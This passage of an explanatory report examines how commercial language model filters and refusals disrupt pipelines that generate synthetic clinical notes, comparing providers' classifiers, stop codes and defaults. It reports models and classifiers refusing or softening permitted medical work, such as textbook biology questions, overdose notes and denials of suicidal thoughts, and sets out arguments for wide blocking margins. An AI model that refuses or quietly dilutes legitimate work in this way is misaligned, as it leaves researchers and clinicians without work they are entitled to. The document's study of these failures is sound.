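# Refusals of clinical text by commercial language model APIs and their effect on synthetic data pipelines

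## Synthetic clinical text and the points at which a request can be refused

Synthetic clinical text consists of medical notes, letters, reports and dialogues about invented patients that resemble real records closely enough to stand in for them. Research teams and health services increasingly produce it with large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They often use a commercial model through its API (application programming interface), which lets a program send requests to the model and receive its answers. A pipeline is a program that makes many such calls in sequence to write a dataset and check it.

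Companies that sell access to language models screen traffic for harmful content and train the models to decline some requests. Clinical text can trigger either safeguard because it routinely covers self-harm, anatomy, drugs, infection and personal details. A refusal can therefore be a block by the filter or a decline by the model. Researchers have seldom measured how often either happens when models write synthetic notes. Most of the evidence comes from models that read real records or answer health questions, and a filter that blocks one kind of task may allow another.

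### Why anyone invents patient records

In *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models*, Poulett, Waterhouse and colleagues (2026) write that attempts to get approval to use real patient records for research are often slow or unsuccessful, and that removing names and other identifiers does not always satisfy the approvers. Their team at NHS England, which oversees the English health service, had run into this problem while building a tool to draft discharge summaries, the letters that tell a family doctor what happened in hospital. According to NHS England's project page, *Synthetic Clinical Notes*, data governance delayed the use of real notes, and the terms of open collections of anonymised notes often allowed only scientific research. The team decided to test the tool on invented patients in the meantime, and to keep using them alongside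 real data later.

Teams also generate clinical text because some diseases leave too few records for a program to learn to recognise them. *Generation of Synthetic Clinical Text* (Alshaikhdeeb, Hemedan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 94 papers and found teams generating text to enlarge small datasets, share records without exposing patients, build and label collections, and help clinicians write. The review concluded that synthetic text did better as a supplement to real documents than as a replacement. For *SynGP500* (2025), Songsiritat, an Australian general practitioner, built 500 notes partly from the national training curriculum so that they would include conditions a single practice would seldom see.

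Software testers want synthetic notes for a slightly different reason: they can control what the notes contain. NHS England's *Can AI Write Clinical Notes?* (2026) proposes using the notes to test software on rare admissions and to see what changes when developers alter a prompt or swap a model. A tester can also plant spelling mistakes or contradictory diagnoses and know exactly where they are.

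Synthetic clinical datasets tend to need difficult cases. The tools that Poulett and colleagues hope to test include safeguarding tools, which look for signs that a child or a vulnerable adult is at risk. Testing these tools requires a dataset that includes cases of abuse or self-harm.

### From a specification, or from a real note

A model can write clinical text from a specification, with no patient's record in the prompt. In *Two Directions for Clinical Data Generation with Large Language Models* (2024), OpenAI's GPT-4 received only the guidelines that human annotators use to mark nine categories of signs and symptoms of Alzheimer's disease. It used these to write fictional notes and pick out 16,047 labelled sentences. Adding them to sentences that experts had labelled in real notes raised the accuracy of a detection program from 0.90 to 0.93. Access to the expert-labelled data requires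 approval from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, but the generated data contained nothing that prevented its public release. One generated sample, however, has a man receiving his Alzheimer's diagnosis in an emergency department, which the paper calls unlikely.

Specifications vary in detail. *MedSynth* (2025) starts from a disease description in ICD-10, the international classification of diseases, and uses four model roles: one invents a scenario, one judges it, one writes the note and one polishes it. The model writing the note also gets a sample note from an existing collection as a guide to format.

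The alternative is to have the model reword a real note, as in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026), which deals with rephrasing on the scale of a million notes. Rewriting starts from the detail of real practice, but it also puts the real patient's privacy at risk. Alshaikhdeeb and colleagues warn that a long sequence copied from the original, or one unusual phrase, can be enough to identify someone, and they advise removing identifiers before generation.

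The choice also affects refusals. A team that writes its own specification decides which sensitive words go into the prompt, but rewriting records means sending whatever they contain, and a filter may stop the job before the model generates any text.

### How many calls stand behind one patient

The NHS England pipeline works from specifications and uses no real data. The dataset released with it in June 2026 covers 70 patients (50 adults and 20 children), each with about 20 to 50 notes. The pipeline used GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in 2024.

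The pipeline begins with a UK-adapted version of Synthea, an open-source simulator of patient populations, which supplies age, gender and similar facts. GPT-4o then adds details such as the next of kin. When GPT-4o also chose the allergies, it gave almost every patient a penicillin allergy, so the team now draws allergies at random according to national prevalence and adds them to the prompt. The program then picks a reason for admission from a hand-made table sorted by sex and age. GPT-4o fills in the ward, current medicines and medical history, and a further call estimates the length of stay.

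The hospital journey is generated over several calls because asking for everything at once produced worse journeys. GPT-4o first writes a bare list of dated events. Another call checks whether the journey stops too early, and another checks whether the events are realistic and rewrites them if not. The model then adds staff, fuller descriptions and decisions. For each event, the program requests one note with a prompt containing the patient's details, every event so far, a template for the type of note and the invented staff member's writing style. A second model call, the validator, compares the note with the event and corrects the note. Finally, a model call inserts abbreviations, and a Python package adds typing errors without using a language model.

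| Stage | What the model does | Fewest calls |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Adds next of kin and other details | 1 per patient |
| Admission | Fills in ward, medicines and history; estimates length of stay | 2 per patient |
| Journey | Lists events; checks for an early stop; checks realism; adds detail | 4 per patient |
| Note | Writes the note; checks it against the event | 2 per note |
| Finishing | Inserts abbreviations | 1 per note |

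A patient with 20 notes therefore needs at least 67 calls, and one with 50 notes at least 157. The minimum for all 70 patients is between about 4,700 and 11,000 calls. These totals are calculated from the published design, and the true number must be higher, since the validator can run repeatedly, some notes need extra calls to choose which warning symptoms or examinations to mention, and a badly formatted answer may go back to a model for repair. Poulett and colleagues report neither a call count nor a refusal rate.

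The effect of a refusal depends on the stage at which it happens. A refused note leaves a gap in the patient's record, but if the patient's whole journey is refused, the dataset loses that patient. Each note's prompt also repeats the earlier events, so an overdose recorded on admission passes through the filter again with every later note, including the physiotherapist's. A single event can therefore cause several refusals, which affects how they should be counted.

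### The path of one request

When a call asks for a ward round note from the morning after that overdose, a content filter usually checks the prompt before the model starts work. The filter is a classifier, separate from the main model, that the provider runs to detect forbidden material. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, which covers OpenAI models on the company's Azure cloud, describes a set of classifiers that process both the prompt and the answer. Google Cloud documents two blocking points for its Gemini models, and a prompt blocked at the first never reaches the model.

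If the prompt passes, the model may write the note or politely decline. The text then goes through the filter on answers. Some services stream text, sending it to the user in pieces as the model produces it, and there the filter runs while the model is still writing. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes classifiers that intervene partway through an answer from its Claude models.

*The Average Patient* (2026), a study in which 17 language models played psychiatric patients, reports filtering of both prompts and replies. It is one of the few sources on refusals during generation, but it covers questionnaires and interviews rather than clinical notes. The cloud platform's filter blocked some questionnaire prompts before any model answered. In the interviews, a question about suicidal thoughts reached Meta's Llama 3.3, but the filter removed many of the replies.

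### What comes back instead of a note

In a filter block, a content filter stops the request or the answer. The program that requested the overdose note receives an error, a code or an empty answer, depending on the provider and the filter.

In a model refusal, the model responds with ordinary text such as "I'm sorry, I can't write about an overdose." Anthropic lists this separately from classifier refusals and describes its format as a standard text response. A pipeline that saves any text it receives would store the refusal as the patient's ward round note.

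A softened answer is harder to spot. Suppose a prompt describes a patient who took 30 paracetamol tablets at midnight, alone, intending to die. The model returns a fluent, well-laid-out note about someone "admitted after taking medication", without the number, the hour or the intent. Studies classify such answers differently. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-step severity scale on which step two, the "soft/partial refusal", covers limited compliance that may omit key details. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of mental health conversations, counts as refusal any failure to engage with the request as the context demands, including a change of subject. Dataset builders have good reason to separate softened answers from open refusals, because a softened answer looks like a success. The NHS England validator, which checks that every detail of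 an event appears in the note, might catch the omissions, provided the model does not soften the correction as well.

Truncation means that an answer stops before it is complete, because a filter stopped it or it reached a length limit. In Microsoft's streaming arrangement, the service sends text until a classifier detects something it must filter, so the program may be left with a note that ends at "Patient states that she took". Poulett and colleagues found that GPT-4o also often stopped early on long hospital journeys with no filter involved. It broke off "for brevity" and offered to continue, which is why the call that checks for an early stop exists.

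### Why ordinary medicine resembles forbidden content

Filters screen for subjects that medicine cannot avoid. Microsoft's self-harm category covers language about physical actions intended to injure or kill oneself, which makes up nearly all of a suicide risk assessment, even when the patient is safe. Doctors record the absence of suicidal thoughts as carefully as their presence. *The Average Patient* tested the filter directly and found that it blocked a denial of suicidal thoughts that repeated the wording of the question, and passed only denials that did not name what was being denied. This makes realistic notes harder to generate. Clinicians who reviewed early output from the NHS England pipeline complained that the notes did not show staff ruling out warning symptoms, so the team added a model call to fix this. In notes for a psychiatric admission, that fix would add the kind of sentence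 that the filter blocked.

An overdose history fits the same category even more closely. It has to state the substance, amount, time and intention, because treatment depends on them.

Text about infant feeding can fall under a different category, sexual content, which Microsoft defines beginning with language about anatomical organs and genitals. *MedAlign* (2023), in which models answered clinicians' questions about real records, reports that Azure's filter rejected the phrase "she pushes out the nipple with her tongue", from a description of a baby who was struggling to breastfeed. In MedAlign the models were reading records, but a synthetic note from a health visitor would need much the same words.

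A hospital infection report names a microbe, describes how it grew in the laboratory and lists the antibiotics that fail against it. Some of the same vocabulary is used for biological weapons, which are among the targets of the filters described in Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, a help page for an earlier Claude model. Anthropic describes those filters as narrow and accepts that they will sometimes block legitimate requests. Invented personal details can also resemble material that a filter is meant to catch. The NHS England dataset gives each patient a full name, a date of birth and an NHS number, and Microsoft supports a filter that looks for personally identifiable information in answers and cannot tell convincing invented details from real ones.

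Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request. Whether a request is harmless depends partly on who is asking and why, which a classifier has little means of detecting. A note that records a drug, a dose and a death is useful in a test dataset but could be dangerous to someone planning suicide. Many cases are clear-cut, though. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found that Anthropic's Fable 5 refused questions about standard cases of inherited metabolic disease and physiology that medical students revise for exams. The model was being asked to answer questions rather than write notes. Anthropic's example of what its biology classifier targets is a prediction of how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's shell. Either the classifier was acting far outside that scope or some undocumented mechanism caused the refusals, and the study could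 not determine which from outside the system.

A model can also refuse a request because of other text in the prompt. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, tested systems that add retrieved documents to the user's question, with medicine among the subjects. Harmful passages in those documents triggered refusals even when the question was benign, and the effect varied by model. A pipeline that includes a whole real record in the prompt, or a patient's full history before each new note, builds similarly structured prompts.

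## How the providers' filters judge a medical prompt and what they send back

Whether a filter blocks a clinical prompt depends on how a team accesses the model, and only partly on the model itself. Microsoft's Azure cloud runs every prompt to a GPT model through a self-harm classifier, including a ward round note from the morning after an overdose, while OpenAI's own API concentrates its checks on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Google leaves its adjustable filters off by default, Anthropic's classifiers can stop a request without returning a score, and Amazon lets customers build much of the filtering themselves.

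This section relies mainly on the providers' documentation from 2026, which describes how the filters are supposed to work but gives no error rates for clinical notes.

### Microsoft Azure

Azure's classifiers rate each text as safe, low, medium or high in four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The default policy that Microsoft documented in June 2026 blocks prompts and answers rated medium or high in any category. It also checks prompts for jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to break its rules) and checks answers for copied text and code.

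As written, Microsoft's severity levels allow for a good deal of medical text. The safe level for self-harm expressly includes medical contexts, and the low level for sexual content includes medical prescriptions and diagnoses. But the boundary between low and medium is unclear for self-harm. Microsoft puts "personal experiences related to self-harm, including seeking professional help" at low, but "personal experiences about self-harm/suicide" at medium. A patient's account of taking 30 tablets and then calling an ambulance fits both descriptions.

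Safeguarding notes are at greater risk of being flagged. The high level for sexual content covers any explicit or potential reference to underage sex, with no exception for a clinician who records what a child has disclosed. The high level for violence includes references to stalking and to forced medical procedures, so a psychiatric note about treatment without consent could in principle be rated high. These are readings of the definitions, and a trained classifier may be stricter or laxer than they suggest.

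Users' complaints suggest that it is often stricter. Müller (2025), in *Azure OpenAI*, a post on Microsoft's question-and-answer forum, described software that turns psychologists' dictation into notes. Azure reliably blocked phrases such as "no self-injury intentions", even after the developers had adjusted the filter settings. A Microsoft moderator replied that the system cannot inherently distinguish a clinical assessment from a real expression of intent. A month later, Elhanafy (2025), in *Handling Content Filters for generating SOAP Notes for a Medical Use Case*, described a program that writes SOAP notes (subjective, objective, assessment, plan) from recorded appointments. Some runs ended incomplete even though the developer had set the self-harm filter to its lowest blocking level. Both posts concern notes of real consultations, and neither gives a count, so they don't show how common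 the problem is. They are consistent with the blocked denials of suicidal thoughts in *The Average Patient*.

Customers can raise or lower the threshold separately for prompts and answers, but Microsoft requires approval to turn the filters off. Microsoft trained and tested the four classifiers in English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese, and warns that quality may vary in other languages, so a team generating notes in Dutch or Polish has less reason to trust the published levels.

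Azure's response depends on whether the filter blocks the prompt or the answer. For a blocked prompt, Azure returns HTTP status 400, which means that the server rejected the request, with the error code `content_filter`. For a blocked answer, it returns status 200, which means success, and sets the `finish_reason` field to `content_filter`. The response then normally contains no text, though Microsoft notes that long answers occasionally come back in part. If a program requests several versions of a note in one call, Azure can withhold one and return the rest.

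When Azure's filter is down or too slow, the request still completes without filtering. The only sign is an error in the `content_filter_results` field, with the message "The contents are not filtered". A prompt or answer that the filter usually blocks can therefore succeed during an outage, and a team that does not read that field will not know why.

Sometimes the block covers more than one request. Alvarez (2025), in *unexpected OpenAI API Resource Block*, reported that Azure had temporarily blocked a whole account resource, returning status 403 and citing behaviour that might violate its content policy. Alvarez suspected that study material uploaded by medical students had triggered the block, but the error message did not confirm this.

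### Google

Google offers its Gemini models through a cloud platform for businesses and through a simpler API for developers. The cloud platform's adjustable filters cover hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. Self-harm has no category of its own, and the closest is dangerous content, which Google's *Safety and content filters* defines as promoting or enabling access to harmful goods, services and activities. A record of a patient's past self-harm does not obviously fit that definition.

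In each category, the cloud platform scores a text from 0 to 1 on the probability that it is harmful and on how severe the harm would be. It then labels each score negligible, low, medium or high. In Google's sample output, an answer blocked for dangerous content has a probability score of 0.95 (high) and a severity score of 0.43 (medium).

A customer who turns a filter on sets its threshold at low, medium or high. Under the default method, the filter blocks text if either its probability score or its severity score reaches that threshold. Google's *Safety settings* illustrates the difference between the scores with two sentences about a robot: "punched me" might be more likely to be unsafe, while "slashed me up" is arguably more severe. A sober account of an attempted hanging might score low on probability and high on severity. The customer can switch to a method that uses probability alone,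 which is also how the developer API works. The same clinical note could therefore pass through one Google service and be blocked by the other at what looks like the same threshold.

For Gemini 2.5 and later models, these filters are off unless the customer turns them on. When they are off, the cloud platform also returns no scores. Google's documentation is inconsistent about the default, since its instructions for raw web requests to the cloud platform still list it as "medium and above". A team that depends on the setting would be safer specifying it in every request.

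Customers cannot turn off some filters. On Google's cloud platform, one blocks prohibited content, usually child sexual abuse material, in prompts and answers. Another blocks answers that contain sensitive personally identifiable information (SPII). The developer API also has permanent child safety protections. Neither service documents an exemption for clinical records of abuse.

When the cloud platform blocks a prompt, its response includes a `blockReason`, such as `PROHIBITED_CONTENT`. When it blocks an answer, it empties the content field and sets `finishReason` to `SAFETY` (for the adjustable filters), `SPII` (for personal information) or `PROHIBITED_CONTENT`. An answer that hit the length limit carries `MAX_TOKENS`, so the program can tell an answer cut off for length from one blocked by a filter.

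The developer API's current interface, Interactions, returns every block as a failed request with status 400 and the error code `safety`, `jailbreak`, `prohibited_content` or `blocklist`. The last three always refer to the input. `safety` can refer to the input or the answer, so a team cannot tell from the code whether its specification or the model's note caused the block.

### Anthropic

Recent Claude models run behind classifiers that return a category but no score. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five categories. `bio` covers requests that could enable biological harm, such as dangerous laboratory methods, and `cyber` covers harmful computer security work. `frontier_llm` covers help with building competing AI models, and `reasoning_extraction` covers attempts to copy out the model's internal reasoning. Everything else in the usage policy falls under `general_harms`. Anthropic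 acknowledges that beneficial life sciences work can trigger `bio` and that benign work can trigger `general_harms`.

An infection report would most plausibly fall under `bio`, and an overdose note under `general_harms`. The `general_harms` label could mean self-harm, sexual content or violence, whereas Azure's error identifies which of these was the cause. Some refusals have no category, and Anthropic describes that empty value as normal and permanent.

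Anthropic's guidance on refusals gives customers two options, changing the prompt or sending the request to another Claude model, and describes no threshold they can adjust. However, a separate programme gives verified life science professionals more permissive safeguards.

Anthropic's API returns status 200 for a refused request, as it does for a successful one. It uses status 400 for input that fails validation. In a refusal, the `stop_reason` field is set to `refusal`, and a `stop_details` object gives the category and a short explanation. If the classifier intervenes before the model has written anything, the content is an empty list. If it intervenes partway through a streamed answer, the program has already received part of a note, which Anthropic advises discarding. Anthropic also marks a refused request as `succeeded` in a batch, where a customer submits many requests together and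 collects the results later.

### OpenAI's own API

OpenAI publishes less about what its API scores, but it describes a safety process, introduced with GPT-5, that classifies requests by risk level. An organisation whose requests repeatedly reach high risk levels gets an error and a warning email. If such requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model. Enforcement currently focuses on suspicious biological or chemical activity.

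That description does not mention self-harm. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* presents the company's classifier for general harmful content, the Moderation API, as a free tool that developers may add to their own applications. An overdose note sent directly to OpenAI is therefore probably more likely to meet a model refusal than a filter block, while on Azure a filter block may be more likely. This is an inference from the two sets of documentation, and a team could check it by sending the same prompts to both services.

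Biological requests get closer attention. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, an extra automated check can delay an answer, and the service may not return an answer that fails the check. OpenAI also trains its models to give the general public high-level explanations of subjects such as virology experiments and genetic engineering, and to withhold actionable steps. These answers are softened by design, which should seldom affect a discharge letter but might affect a synthetic laboratory report that needs to describe a procedure.

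OpenAI does not document a threshold that customers can adjust for these checks. Customers can attach an identifier to each end user, so that a block applies to one person instead of the whole organisation. A pipeline run by one team has no separate end users, so its high-risk scores would all count against the same account. OpenAI also runs an access programme for vetted life science institutions.

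When a filter stops an answer, OpenAI's API can return the status `incomplete` with the reason `content_filter`. An answer cut off at the token limit has the reason `max_output_tokens` instead. If the model itself refuses, the content type is `refusal` rather than `output_text`, so a program can detect at least some model refusals without reading the prose. Anthropic's format does not allow this. A flagged prompt can also produce an error. In August 2025, a user posted one to OpenAI's forum under the heading *Why are simple prompts flagged as violating policy?* It had the type `invalid_request_error` and the code `invalid_prompt`, and its message mentioned a possible policy violation without naming a category.

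### Amazon Bedrock

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells access to models from several developers through a service called Bedrock. Bedrock's main filtering tool is a guardrail, a set of filters that the customer configures and includes with requests. AWS's *Create your guardrail* lists content filters for hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks. Self-harm is again missing, so an overdose note would have to resemble violence or misconduct to trigger one of them.

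According to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a guardrail rates each text none, low, medium or high by how likely it is to belong in a category, whereas Azure rates severity. A mild insult can therefore get a high rating if it is clearly an insult. The customer sets the strength of each filter, separately for prompts and answers, and AWS notes that a stronger setting makes blocking more likely.

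These filters do nothing until a customer creates a guardrail. The console's suggested settings are medium strength for the five harm categories and high strength for prompt attacks, according to *Policy*, a settings reference from the cloud management software company Turbot.

When a guardrail blocks a prompt or answer, Converse, Bedrock's common interface for conversation models, returns the `stopReason` `guardrail_intervened`. It also returns a fuller trace if the customer has enabled it, as AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* explains. The customer writes the messages that replace blocked prompts and answers, using the separate fields listed in AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters*. A pipeline that checks only the text could mistake one of these messages for a clinical note.

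AWS also lists the stop value `content_filtered`, which presumably covers filtering outside the customer's guardrail. It does not list `refusal`, the value Anthropic uses, so code that calls Claude through Converse must detect refusals another way.

### Invented identities and written reasoning

Invented personal details that make a synthetic record look real, such as the names and NHS numbers in the NHS England dataset, may cause refusals even when the medical content is bland.

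The risk looks greatest on Google's cloud platform, because customers cannot switch off the SPII filter on answers. Google's description of the filter does not list the identifiers it covers, so we don't know whether it reacts to an invented NHS number. We also found no published test of any provider's personal-data filter on synthetic notes, so we are only inferring that invented identifiers trigger these filters. A simple test would be to generate the same uneventful discharge letter with and without the identity numbers and compare the stop codes.

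Azure's default policy for text models does not include its filter for personal information. Rehman (2025), in *Default Content Filters Blocking Legitimate Personal Data in Real-Time GPT Bots*, nevertheless reported that the default filter sometimes blocked users' phone numbers. A Microsoft moderator agreed that this can happen and attributed it to the medium-severity thresholds. But none of the four severity categories covers phone numbers, and Rehman's post includes no log showing which category triggered the blocks.

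Bedrock customers can set a guardrail to block, mask or ignore each of 31 built-in types of personal data, according to Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*, a personal site with study material on AWS. In a synthetic dataset, masking would be harder to notice than blocking, because the note would come back complete except for its invented names and numbers. A team testing software that removes identifiers may need exactly those details.

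The second feature is a field for written reasoning, for which the evidence is firmer because Anthropic documents the trigger. Developers often ask a model to set out its reasoning before it gives a verdict, since this can improve the verdict and helps people to check it. In a synthetic notes pipeline, they would most naturally do this in a checking call, such as one that judges whether a hospital journey is realistic and returns a field named `reasoning` followed by yes or no. On Claude models, such a request can produce a refusal in the category `reasoning_extraction`. Anthropic's examples include a scratchpad that the model fills in before it answers, a `thinking` or `trace` field in structured output, and a running log of the model's reasoning. The wording that triggers the refusal may be in a system prompt or a tool description, separate from the clinical text.

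Refusals of this kind should cluster by pipeline stage rather than by diagnosis. If the realism check fails as readily for a sprained ankle as for an overdose, the check's wording is the more likely cause. Anthropic recommends changing the prompt because it has no recommended fallback model for this category. Developers can ask for a short explanation or the evidence behind a result. If they want to see how the model reasoned, they can ask the API for a summary in a separate part of the response.

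### Why a provider blocks requests it expects to be harmless

Some refusals of ordinary medical prompts are classifier errors, while others result from where the provider deliberately set the boundary. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which deals with cybersecurity, describes classifiers that the company sets to fire on some requests it knows are likely benign. Anthropic calls this band of requests the safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also limits what attackers can reach, because someone who finds a minor way around the classifier will usually get only the harmless material just inside the boundary.

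Anthropic applied the same approach to biology and launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company's assessments indicated the model could give a malicious user significant help that was not available elsewhere. Harmful and useful research can also look the same, and skilled attackers exploit the resemblance. For example, makers of live vaccines grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came out of work on toxic components of snake venom. A harmful request that the classifier misses could contribute to a catastrophe, whereas a harmless one that it blocks is sent to a less capable model in Anthropic's own products. Anthropic argues that the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months.

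Suppose that letting one dangerous request through does a million times as much damage as refusing a harmless one. Blocking is then worthwhile whenever the chance that a request is dangerous exceeds about one in a million, and nearly everyone refused will be innocent. The figure of a million is illustrative, but any ratio of that order would justify blocking requests that are very unlikely to be dangerous. The argument also assumes that a refusal denies the attacker something, which is plausible for advice on growing a pathogen but not for anything in a school textbook.

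Fable 5's early classifier blocked textbook material. In a small independent test in June 2026, seconds0 gave the model 120 harmless multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used academic benchmark. The classifier blocked 43, including all 15 on high-school biology and 11 of 15 on virology. An older Claude model, Opus 4.8, answered all 120. The test covered exam questions rather than note writing, and it predates the narrower filter that Anthropic introduced in August.

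Fable 5 still does not handle requests that Anthropic considers dual-use (open to both beneficial and harmful purposes), such as those involving virology and toxicology. Hospitals routinely treat poisoned patients, and the notes on these patients contain a lot of toxicology. Anthropic expects the revised filter to give health professionals more support with clinical tasks, but has not said whether it considers a poisoning record dual-use. In September 2026 it measured low volumes of false positives in the `bio` category, but it published no figure. Even if the volume is low across all customers, the rate could still be high for a team that generates only infectious disease notes.

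OpenAI makes a similar tradeoff. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims. In the forum thread *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a diabetes researcher complained of a delay on every turn and occasional blocks on benign requests. This is only one user's complaint, but even short delays would add up in a pipeline that makes thousands of calls.

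The catastrophe argument does not apply to self-harm, the subject most likely to stop a psychiatric note on Azure. The Microsoft moderator who answered Müller instead justified strictness by saying that the system should catch language that could indicate imminent risk. That makes good sense for a public chatbot, but in a synthetic data pipeline the person at risk is invented, and the developer who reads the output is in no danger from it. Someone seeking a lethal dose could still disguise the question as a request for a clinical note. But a wide safety margin is harder to justify for self-harm than for biology, because the potential harm is smaller and the filter blocks notes needed to test suicide-prevention tools.

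The table lists the filters and their signals by access path. It omits model refusals that arrive as ordinary text, which can happen on any path.

| Access path | What the filter scores | Default | What the customer can change | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | Severity of hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm | Blocks medium and high, in prompts and answers | Threshold for each category; approval needed to turn filters off | Prompt: HTTP 400, code `content_filter`. Answer: `finish_reason` `content_filter` |
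| Google cloud platform | Probability and severity of hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit and dangerous content | Adjustable filters off since Gemini 2.5; prohibited content and SPII always on | Threshold and scoring method; fixed filters cannot change | Prompt: `blockReason`. Answer: `finishReason` `SAFETY`, `SPII` or `PROHIBITED_CONTENT`, with no content |
| Google developer API (Interactions) | Probability only, in the same four categories plus jailbreaks | Adjustable filters off since Gemini 2.5; child safety protections always on | Threshold for each category | HTTP 400 with code `safety`, `prohibited_content`, `blocklist` or `jailbreak` |
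| Anthropic API | Policy category, with no score returned | Classifiers on; no published threshold | No documented threshold; other models and a verification programme | HTTP 200, `stop_reason` `refusal`, category such as `bio` or `general_harms` |
| OpenAI API | Risk level, with a focus on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity | Checks on; no published threshold | No documented threshold; user identifiers and an access programme | `incomplete` with reason `content_filter`, or an error such as `invalid_prompt`; model refusals can have type `refusal` |
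| Amazon Bedrock (AWS) | Confidence that text is hate, insult, sexual, violence, misconduct or prompt attack | No guardrail until the customer creates one; console suggests medium for the five harm categories | Strength of each filter, personal-data handling and the replacement message | `stopReason` `guardrail_intervened`, with the customer's own message |

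## Recognising and counting refusals

A pipeline can fail to produce a usable note even when the model hasn't refused. The connection may drop, the answer may reach its length limit, or the model may return text that the program cannot read. If the pipeline saves the stop codes in the table above, the team can use them to identify the cause in many of these cases. Otherwise the team has to guess whether the model refused, and a wrong guess can change a study's conclusions.

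### Empty answers without a stop code

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) put 60 medical scenarios to each of six language models ten times. The models answered health questions, such as how to come off a sedative safely, rather than writing notes. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 returned 86 empty answers out of 600, and the study labelled 85 of them as filtered. It assumed that an answer with no text but more than 100 output tokens (the word fragments in which providers count and bill text) had lost its text to a filter. An earlier version of the paper attributed the empty answers to a filter that reacted to dense pharmacological vocabulary, because most of them followed questions worded as a doctor would ask them.

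All 85 empty answers had used the full 2,048 tokens that the study allowed. Many recent models reason in hidden text before they answer, and that text can count towards the output limit, so a model can reach the limit before it starts its answer. Finished answers vary in length, so a filter that removed them would probably have left varied token counts. The identical counts therefore suggest that the length limit was the cause, although a filter could also have acted on answers that had reached it. The cause cannot now be known because the study did not save the finish reasons, which could have identified it. The current version of the paper calls the answers "empty outputs".

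How empty answers are scored has a large effect on the results. Gringras scored each answer for what it left out, from 0 (a workable way forward) to 4 (total refusal), and gave empty answers a 4. GPT-5.2 averaged 1.13 across 125 scored answers, the second-worst result of the six models. Without the 18 empty answers, it averaged 0.64, which would have been the best.

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem, with better evidence of its cause. It tested 25 models on 718 conversations in which clinicians wrote the part of a user in a suicidal or self-harm crisis. Anthropic's Fable 5 gave an empty final reply in 162 of 2,154 attempts (7.5%). The team had saved a content-filter flag with the affected replies. The empty replies used at most 300 tokens, far below the limit, and typically came back in 2.7 seconds, compared with 16.8 seconds for non-empty replies.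 Another Claude model, Sonnet 5, answered all 162 affected conversations over the same connection, which made a network fault unlikely.

The test was run three times. Fable 5 never produced exactly the same text all three times for any conversation it answered, yet 46 conversations came back empty at the same points in every run. This is consistent with a filter that makes the same decision each time, placed in front of a model whose wording varies. Rein and colleagues could not tell whether the filter belonged to Anthropic or to the gateway they used to reach the model.

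### A sorting procedure

A program can sort most failed calls automatically if it makes its checks in this order:

1. Read the error code and the stop code. If either names a content filter, record a filter block and note whether the filter stopped the prompt or the answer.
2. If no response arrived, or the error reports a timeout, a rate limit or a server fault, record a network fault.
3. If the stop code reports a length limit, the answer used its full token allowance, or the request was too long for the model, record a length limit. Do this even if the answer is empty.
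4. If the answer is empty for no recorded reason, record it as unexplained.
5. If the text declines the task, record a model refusal.
6. If the text does not fit the required format, record malformed output.
7. Compare the remaining answers with the facts in the prompt. If a sensitive fact is missing or toned down, record a possible softened answer.

Anthropic's stop code `refusal` counts as a filter block under step 1, while OpenAI's content type `refusal` marks a model refusal under step 5.

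Filter blocks can also look like bugs in a team's own code. *MultiQ&A* (2025), a large test of general-knowledge questions, counted 2,293 filter failures with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo separately from service faults and rate limits. Blocked prompts raised an `InvalidRequestError`. Blocked answers raised an `AttributeError`, probably because the code tried to read the text of an answer that had none. Python raises the same error when a developer mistypes the name of an attribute.

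Some teams clean their data before counting refusals. *OutSafe-Bench* (2025), a test of offensive content detection, labelled written refusals separately but removed blank responses along with corrupted ones. If a service returns a blank response for a filter block, that rule would delete the block and leave only model refusals in the count.

An answer that reaches the length limit may contain text instead of coming back blank. *Actionable Feedback* (2026), a study of hospital summaries, found that models sometimes repeated the same content until they ran out of tokens. If the stop code is missing, the text may show that an answer is incomplete. *Meissa* (2026), which trains a medical model on other models' outputs, checks for unclosed formatting, missing final punctuation and incomplete JSON. A filter that cut off a streamed answer would leave the same signs, so they show that the answer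 broke off but not why. A request can also be too long before the model writes anything. The code for *Extracting adverse event nature, severity, timelines and resulting interventions from clinical notes*, which ran GPT-4 on Azure, handled token-budget errors separately and retried with a smaller allowance for the answer.

The check for model refusals comes before the format check because a refusal is rarely valid JSON. A pipeline that checked the format first would record "I'm sorry, I can't write about an overdose" as malformed output, and might ask a model to repair it. Models also sometimes put a refusal inside valid JSON, in the field meant for the note.

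Malformed output is worth counting separately from refusals because it may be far more common. *Med-Agentic* (2026), which generates medical training data, dropped about 7.6% of first-pass responses for invalid format or excessive length. In *Dissecting Neuro-Symbolic Quality Assurance for Synthetic Oncology Data Generation* (2026), 148 of 512 synthetic cancer records failed the format check, and almost all of the losses from the quality checks came from one of the models that wrote the records. In either project, a 1% refusal rate would be hidden if all failed generations were counted together.

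### What to save from each call

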